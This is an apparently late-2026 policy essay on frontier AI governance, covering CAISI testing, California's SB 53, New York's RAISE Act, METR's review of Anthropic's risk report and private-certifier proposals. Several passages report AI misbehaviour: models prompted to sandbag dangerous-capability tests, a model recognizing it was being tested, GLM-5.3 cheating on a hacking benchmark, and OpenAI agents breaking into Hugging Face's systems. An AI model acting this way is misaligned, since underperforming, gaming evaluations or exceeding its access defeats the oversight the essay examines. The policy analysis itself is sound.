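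The same assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent on ExploitBench, where CAISI had reported 21.4. The difference is larger than CAISI's standard error would suggest, so the setup or scoring had probably changed. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, but it would matter if a law imposed duties on every model that scored above, say, 23 percent.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

CAISI was not created by statute. President Biden's administration set it up inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute the day after an October 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give it access to new models before and after release. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that it had mostly evaluated models in partnership with the companies that made them. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but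 the office survived. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI that June, according to NIST. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work still uses the name CAISI.

CAISI's work has changed along with its name. It is the industry's main government contact for testing, and the administration's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. Since the 2025 relaunch, all the evaluations on NIST's list of CAISI's work have been of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, with American models included as comparisons. In a May 2026 report, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. These evaluations are useful to American policymakers, but the public learns less from them about the models that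 most Americans use.

The office has little money for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the office's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That is less than a tenth of the training cost of the cheapest model SB 1047 would have covered. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, but it too depends on developers to grant access voluntarily.

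CAISI also lacks stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, his successor resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST now fills in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or withhold findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

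In August, members of Congress began asking why the office had stopped publishing its safety reports. The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the office had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list includes an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model released in mid-August, as well as guidance from October and the November draft on uplift. The more serious gap is in published results on American models.

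In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the office in law, and the House Science Committee approved a bill to create a similar center. Both bills would have kept testing voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies, universities and nonprofits that urged Congress to act, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. The future of the office has since become part of the argument over whether federal law should displace state laws. Permanent status would make it harder for an administration to rename or redirect the office, but would not require developers to cooperate with it.

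For now, CAISI stretches its budget by working with others. It has a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and another to support evaluations of models that federal agencies might buy. The second gives its findings some practical force, because an agency can decline to buy a model that does badly. Scale AI has also produced a test, DualChem, to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). That saves the government work, but Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. An office with a larger budget could write more of its tests itself.

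### Protection and computing power for outside researchers

Independent researchers, rather than officials, could do public testing. In March 2024 hundreds of researchers signed an open letter, hosted by MIT, called *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*. They pointed out that AI companies' terms of service often forbid what safety researchers have to do, such as trying to make a model produce harmful material. Companies can close researchers' accounts or threaten to sue them under anti-hacking laws. The signatories asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who worked in good faith and followed accepted rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers, rather than the companies, would help decide who qualified.

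Context Fund urged Wiener to scrap the text of SB 1047 and enact this protection instead, arguing that the scientific community and the market would then hold developers to account. A statute would be better than a company's promise, which it can withdraw when the research becomes embarrassing. Existing law does not provide this protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this kind of research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the platforms' control of access rather than from copyright law.

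A safe harbor would be especially useful in cases like the chatbot that harms a teenager. A researcher could pose as a lonely 14-year-old for several weeks and publish the conversations, which would help parents, state attorneys general and anyone bringing a negligence suit. A safe harbor would be less useful for biological weapons, because an honest tester and a would-be attacker may ask the same questions, and an alarming answer may be too dangerous to publish. Legal protection also does not give researchers deeper access to the model. An outsider with an ordinary account faces the same filters as any customer, and so cannot measure what the model could do without those filters. CAISI made that measurement for the American models in its GLM-5.2 report.

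Outsiders can do almost anything with open-weight models if they have powerful enough computers. This is one reason both Wiener and Lofgren supported CalCompute, the public computing cluster in SB 1047. California revived the plan in SB 53, a disclosure law that Newsom signed in September 2025. A consortium is supposed to design the cluster and report by January 1, 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The federal equivalent, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024 and lends researchers computing power from government agencies and private companies. A federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

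Universities have also begun to pool their resources. In October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities in ten states that will build and share large computing systems (Gregory, 2026, *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium*). The University of Kentucky's president said that the members had already invested a combined $1 billion in AI. But the consortium is for scientific research in general, so it will add to evaluation capacity only if somebody reserves computing time for testing models and pays people to do the testing.

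### A tester without powers

Measurement could improve nearly every policy that critics proposed. It would help a jury decide whether a developer had been careless, an insurer set a premium, and a legislature see which harms needed a new law. It could also support the critics' position by showing that a model lacked a feared ability. But even a good measurement protects people only if somebody acts on it, and CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release.

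The two July assessments show how timing can matter. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 a month after the model became available for anyone to download. The joint results on Kimi K3 came out four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, when a warning can do the most good. If the institutes had found that Kimi K3 could help a novice make a biological weapon, they could have warned Moonshot and the public, but they could not have stopped the release.

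American developers can also decide how much to show CAISI. A company could send a model only days before launch or withhold the unfiltered version, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to do so. The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether a company has met the framework's conditions.

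The government's guidance for AI agents that escape control has the same weakness. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is aimed at cases like an agent breaking into outside systems during a developer's tests. It tells developers to monitor their agents, preserve evidence, shut down unwanted activity, check containment before starting again, and inform the government and the people affected. The advice is sensible and more specific than anything in SB 1047 on the subject. But all ten practices are voluntary, so the government may hear about an incident only if the developer chooses to report it.

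Even full access would not make a clean result conclusive. A tester can show that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once, but a failure may have many causes, including that the model is holding back. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed they could prompt GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on others. Models also sometimes recognize a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it. A model that behaves well because it notices the test may not behave well afterward.

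Models can also score higher than they should. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3's hacking abilities and found that it had cheated to get some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Testers therefore need skilled staff to read through what a model did and check how it got its answers. Nine countries and the European Union are working on such problems through an international network. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026 and still has open questions about how to evaluate agents (AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026).

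Those who want capacity first can say that all this supports them. A rule produces little but paperwork if it depends on bad tests, and it goes out of date if it names particular ones. In CAISI's report, every model scored at least 95 percent on all three mathematics tests, so those tests no longer distinguish weaker models from stronger ones. A regulator without experts of its own would also have to rely on the companies to explain their results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they select, and proposes a body to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the two government institutes also test models, but the complaint is close to right given how little CAISI has published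 about American models.

Waiting for the science is a problem because it has no clear end point. Testers have to revise their methods for each new generation of models. More than two years after Lofgren's letter, the government is still consulting on how to measure uplift, and the models have improved enormously in that time. Someone who opposes regulation can therefore always ask, perhaps sincerely, for one more study.

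Car safety is a useful precedent. In 1966 Congress told officials to issue the first federal car safety standards by the following January and to base them on existing standards. The government's crash-test ratings program began more than a decade later. Regulators knew less then than they do now, but the duty to set standards gave them a reason to learn more. The comparison has limits, since tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads each year, and those deaths provided evidence that AI regulators do not have and should not wait for.

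A law could instead fund the testing and specify in advance what a finding would trigger. For instance, if CAISI found that a model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the developer would have to add safeguards and have the model tested again before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing program, and fine those that released a system without doing so at least $1 million a day. A milder law could impose no duties on most models until the evidence justified them, which is close to what a16z says it wants. But it would need a date on which basic duties began even if the tests were not ready. Otherwise opponents could block the duties indefinitely by underfunding the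 testing office.

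## Is mandatory disclosure enough?

CAISI can test an American company's private model only if the company agrees. A disclosure law, by contrast, requires developers to tell the public and the government how they manage serious risks, but still lets them decide how much risk to accept. California passed such a law a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, drawing directly on the work he commissioned in place of the bill.

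### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead his expert group. The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on June 17, 2025. In it, the group took no position on any particular bill and described its approach as "trust but verify". On this approach, the state should rely on developers' expertise because they know the most about their models, but it should also make them publish what they do and help outsiders to check it. The group recommended disclosure of safety practices and testing, protection for whistleblowers, a safe harbor for outside researchers, and a system for reporting incidents.

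The group agreed with Lofgren that rigorous methods for evaluating AI did not yet exist, but it did not conclude that the state should wait. In its view, evidence could include modeling, simulations and the history of other industries as well as harms that had already happened, and a law could be designed to produce evidence where it was missing.

Wiener turned much of this into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) quotes the group's three leaders as saying the law moved the state toward their principles. The law left out the safe harbor for researchers.

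### What the law requires

The AGORA archive's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains the full text of the law. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, but it has no $100 million cost test. Instead, it reserves the heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates. Smaller developers above the compute threshold need only issue a basic report on each release, make honest statements about catastrophic risk, report incidents promptly and treat whistleblowers fairly. The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

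"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model's contribution must come from giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, information that people could find elsewhere does not count.

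A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

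The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the originals for five years.

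Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The whistleblower section forbids retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that their company has broken the law. But an engineer outside the covered roles who reports something dangerous but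 legal may have no protection.

SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and no compulsory audit. It is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing report, a misleading statement or a broken promise even if nobody was hurt or in imminent danger. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as "large" and a far smaller share for the leading ones.

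The maximum penalty was $10 million until it was cut late in the bill's passage. An analysis by the California Assembly lists that cut along with several others: contractors lost their whistleblower protection, the public lost access to assessments of internal use, and some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill.

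### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

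| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
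| Penalty possible without harm or an imminent threat | No | Yes | Yes |

The most useful difference may be New York's choice of regulator. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and has long supervised reluctant companies. California's emergency office mainly receives reports. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, points out that financial regulators already have a secure platform states could use to exchange confidential AI reports. However, the act has no whistleblower section, so employees have to rely on New York's general law.

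In mid-2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as based on the other two laws, with additional requirements. The main addition appears to be a yearly independent audit, which lawmakers in Illinois and New York were already considering when Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This support is notable because the institute is a conservative think tank and many conservatives opposed SB 1047.

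### A short label instead of a safety plan

a16z wants disclosure too, but much less of it. The "AI model facts" in its federal roadmap resemble the nutrition label on a box of cereal. They would tell the public who built a model, when it came out, what period its training data covers, what it is for, which languages and media it handles, and what terms govern its use. SB 53 asks every frontier developer for much the same list, and then asks the large ones for their risk assessments as well.

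A label is cheap and easy to check. A labeling requirement is also more likely to survive a legal challenge, because judges accept requirements to state facts more readily than requirements to state opinions. In September 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A company could bring a similar challenge to a law that makes it publish its views on catastrophic risk.

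A label would suit a customer choosing between products, but it would do little in any of the cases that led to these bills. A parent could not learn from it how a chatbot handles talk of suicide, nor could a biosecurity official learn whether an open-weight model can help someone make a pathogen.

### Duties that attach to the company

Any disclosure law has to define which developers it covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act start from the computing power used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that this is a mistake and that the law should instead regulate the large companies at the frontier, identified by what they spend.

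Their case begins with OpenAI's o1, which appeared in the same month as Newsom's veto. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach it to reason at length before answering, and it beat other leading models at mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many frontier models in those subjects, though it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. Models like these perform better when given more time to think about a question, which requires more computing after training is over.

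Even the training total is hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's main training run and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts both, and the total of 9 × 10^25 is just below its threshold of 10^26. If the developer used another 2 × 10^25 operations to generate artificial training data, the law would cover the model only if those operations count, and the statute does not mention them. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar questions about failed training runs, models that keep learning after release, and models whose design came from an earlier AI. Each state might answer differently, and companies would have a reason to choose the answer that kept them exempt.

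A law could apply instead to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. As an illustration, they suggest covering developers that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one. Corporate spending changes more slowly than training methods, and legislators understand it better.

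Regulating the company also covers risks that do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor the company's AI. Dozens of small models, each below the threshold, might work together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks, where a failure in the company's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become riskier after the manufacturer ships it.

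SB 53 partly regulates the company rather than the model. A model triggers its duties, but its revenue test applies to the company, and the framework it requires must cover security, governance and internal use. SB 53's thresholds are harder to change than those in SB 1047, which a state agency could have updated. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them.

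A spending test still misses capable models from companies that spend less, which was one of Newsom's complaints about SB 1047. The compute threshold has the same weakness. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in October that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such omissions because regulators have limited expertise and should focus it on the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They are probably right as long as frontier models are expensive to develop. They also leave open what covered companies must do, so their proposal would work equally well with a disclosure law or with something like SB 1047.

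### Do published promises bind?

Disclosure is supposed to change what companies do in three ways. A company that has published a promise can be punished for breaking it. Researchers, journalists and rivals can read its plans and point out weaknesses. And officials learn enough to write better rules later. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so there is almost a year of evidence on all three.

The first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53 came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The law partly worked as intended, since an outsider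 compared OpenAI's promise with its product and could cite a statute. But the dispute also shows that vague promises are harder to enforce, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

A more serious test followed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the incident and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The law did not apply because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialized, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed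 to provoke that behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under SB 1047, whose broader reporting rule covered cases in which a model raised the risk of critical harm by acting without a user's request. California therefore gave up early warning of the kind of near miss that legislators most need to learn from.

The state has pursued OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without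 adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) also describes allegations of deceptive safety claims and danger to the public. Laws against deception and public nuisance are much older than SB 53, but published frameworks may still help such a case because they record what a company said it would do. As of early December, no penalty under SB 53 itself had become public.

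### What an outside reader can catch

Anthropic's reports on its own risks are the best-documented test of whether outsiders can find weaknesses. The company publishes far more than SB 53 requires. Its 186-page August 2026 report disclosed that a filter for dangerous chemical and biological requests had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed alarming things it did not have to.

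METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed what these reports say about AI speeding up AI research. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may outpace the people meant to check them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized the February report for relying heavily on a survey of 16 employees and for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before AI fully automated it.

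More troubling, the public version of the August report was less informative than the private one about whether Anthropic had reached a warning threshold set by its policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two but added that the company had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

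METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A parallel study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on unreleased benchmark scores, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

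That figure is uncertain. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR's main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that roughly 80 percent of the increase was due to AI. Anthropic's public sentence may therefore have been literally true, but it was misleading because it left out the company's own doubt on the one point where that doubt determined whether to raise an alarm. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

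SB 53 would have been little help here. It prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith, and a central estimate just below two would be a respectable defense. Faster research may not even count as a "catastrophic risk" under the law. METR found the discrepancy because Anthropic let it read the private version, which no California law required Anthropic to do. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

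The public could not have found the problem from the published report alone. A company that shows nobody its private estimates will never face this criticism, so the problem doesn't show that Anthropic is less reliable than its rivals. Disclosure laws have to avoid punishing the most open companies because they are the easiest to catch.

### What officials have learned

Officials released less information about the first year. The emergency office's first summary of incidents and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are both due on January 1, 2027. Both must be anonymized and aggregated, which will be difficult because the law covers only a handful of companies and almost any detail could identify one of them. The underlying reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot yet count the incidents that companies have reported or compare them with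 the incidents they should have reported.

Basic questions about how to run the law are also unsettled. In *Trust but Verify*, a long implementation guide published in November, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) treat as undecided which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident information. They want California to make sure it hears about serious incidents and to build up the organizations that can verify companies' claims.

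Even so, on November 18 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards for developers, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency power to shut AI systems down, and a cap on self-improving AI, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). This is a big change for the governor who vetoed SB 1047, and parts of the proposal go further than that bill did. Defenders of disclosure can fairly say that they always meant it as a first step. But the Hugging Face break-in was public knowledge without SB 53, and probably did more to change minds than any confidential filing.

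### Following a weak plan

The main gap in SB 53 is that it requires a framework to describe how a company approaches each subject but sets no minimum for any of them. For example, one developer might promise to delay any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon until outside experts have approved its safeguards, while another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both release such a model after a hurried internal review, only the first has violated the law. The second could even publish the model's weights, as long as its framework allowed this and its transparency report summarized the assessment honestly.

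The first developer can also lower its standard by changing its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to find the justification convincing. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on a company no matter how little it promised.

Defenders of disclosure reply, much as Anthropic did over SB 1047, that a legal minimum might lock in the wrong methods. Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar argument about acting too early or too late. Weak plans are also embarrassing once they are public, since customers, investors and employees can compare them with a rival's. Because SB 53 leaves existing negligence law in place, a plaintiff can also use a stricter rival's framework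 to show a jury what a careful company would have done.

This reply is reasonable for a period of learning, but it was stronger in September 2025 than it is now. Embarrassment works on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and the companies with the weakest safety plans are likely to care least. Negligence suits still face the same problems of proof. And even while the best methods are uncertain, a legislature can require a few things that hardly anyone disputes, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons before publishing its weights.

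One way to strengthen mandatory disclosure would be to keep the published frameworks and add a minimum standard. In an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed that federal standards define an adequate framework, that the government have independent assurance that companies meet those standards, and that officials have regular, confidential access to information about models in internal use and about the automation of AI research. The minimum would stop a company from complying by promising almost nothing. Independent assurance would address the problem METR found, that the published account was less candid than the private one, but how well it works depends on who does the checking and what the company has to show them.

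## Can private auditors and voluntary commitments do a regulator's work?

Under Ball's 2025 framework for private governance, private organizations would check developers, and the government would supervise those organizations. The argument is that specialist bodies can write and enforce rules more cheaply than a traditional agency and can better understand a developer's systems. Ball also expects AI to change oversight, with small teams using AI agents to write tests and monitor companies automatically. The framework calls for several organizations to try different methods.

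### How Ball's scheme would work

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private regulators. In a federal version, its members would include officials such as the director of NIST, as well as people whom Congress and the president appoint. The commission checks that applicants have the technical skill for the job and are independent of the industry, but it cannot write broad rules of its own.
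2. Each licensed body publishes technical standards for safety and security. Developers can apply to any of these bodies for a certificate, or to none.
3. The body audits each certified developer once a year and can withdraw its certificate if it does not comply.
4. A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
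5. The commission periodically audits the private bodies. If one has been negligent, for instance by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its license, and every developer it certified then loses immunity.

The immunity does not protect a developer from consumer protection or civil rights law, or from claims over its own use of a model. A company could still sue the developer if an escaped agent damaged its systems.

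Cases where a chatbot harms a teenager are less clear. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use, so under this scheme a court might first have to decide whether a suicidal boy had misused the product. A statute would need to settle that in advance.

Ball also suggests a weaker version in which full immunity would apply only to smaller incidents, for example those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, either courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, or the developer would have no protection. Developers could then still be sued over the worst disasters, although they may be unable to pay the damages.

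### From regulatory markets to SB 813

Ball took much of this from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they proposed that governments require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Companies could switch between regulators, which would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would set the outcomes the regulators had to achieve.

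Ball changed both of those features. He replaced the legal obligation with immunity from lawsuits, and lawmakers would set measurable targets, such as a number of harmful incidents, only once they had more data. These changes make the scheme easier for the industry to accept, but they remove the parts that would have bound a reluctant company.

California considered a similar plan in 2025. SB 813, by Democratic state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defense against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, sponsored the bill. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May and did not pass that year.

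In 2026 legislators and governors became more interested in audits, but mostly as a requirement rather than something developers accept in exchange for a legal benefit. Illinois's SB 315 appears to require an independent audit every year, and the third-party oversight that Newsom proposed in November would be mandatory. Democrats in Congress are also preparing bills that would require independent testing. These plans are closer to Hadfield and Clark's original idea than to SB 813, because a developer could not avoid the checks by giving up a legal benefit.

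### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Credit rating agencies offer a warning about private auditors, because companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Before 2008, banks that packaged mortgages into securities could take them to whichever agency offered the best rating, so an agency that was too strict lost business. Congress's financial crisis commission reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. The government had formally recognized the three largest agencies, much as Ball's commission would license certifiers, and all three kept that recognition after the crisis.

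Ball anticipated this problem, and the main safeguard is that if the commission revokes a certifier's license, all of the certifier's clients lose their immunity. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier they know to be lax, since they could lose their immunity if another client's model causes a disaster. Ball also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

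The threat of losing immunity steers developers away from lenient certifiers only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose immunity saves a developer $200 million a year in expected claims, and meeting a strict certifier's standards costs $120 million a year, while meeting a lenient one's costs $40 million. The lenient certifier is $80 million a year cheaper. If revocation costs the developer one year of immunity, the strict certifier is the better choice only if the lenient one's chance of losing its license each year is above 40 percent ($80 million divided by $200 million), which is higher than any regulator's revocation rate.

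The incentive would be much stronger if revocation also exposed developers to claims for past harm. If five years of claims, worth $1 billion, were at stake, an 8 percent yearly chance of revocation would be enough. Ball does not say whether revocation would be retroactive, but a legislature that adopted the scheme should probably make it so.

Officials might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's license. Only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so one popular certifier might cover most of them, and revoking its license would suddenly expose most of the industry to lawsuits. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 over its work for Enron left four large accounting firms. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled with it, partly because a conviction might have left only three.

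Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and would reserve it for serious misconduct. The commission would therefore need smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, but the scheme does not provide them. It would also need skilled staff, because otherwise it might not learn that a certifier was lax until after a disaster.

A simpler remedy is to stop developers from choosing their certifier. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, though the final law only ordered a study of the idea. Assigning certifiers would remove their incentive to please clients, but also the competition that Ball values.

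Trout thinks that proposals like Ball's needlessly create a new system, because insurance is a mature industry that governments already know how to regulate. Insurers have one clear advantage over certifiers, since they lose their own money if they trust a careless company. But this advantage is limited, because insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers.

### Developers that never opt in

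A developer that stays out of Ball's scheme has the same legal duties as before. Injured people can still sue it and state disclosure laws still apply, but no private body audits it and the commission has no power over it. Ball accepts this deliberately, since the scheme would compete with ordinary tort law and developers would show which they preferred by joining or staying out.

This is a reasonable way to find out what developers prefer, but their preferences are a poor guide to what protects the public. As with any safe harbor, a developer will join only if it expects lawsuits to cost it more than certification. The scheme therefore depends on the threat of lawsuits, which Ball considers unsuitable for governing frontier AI.

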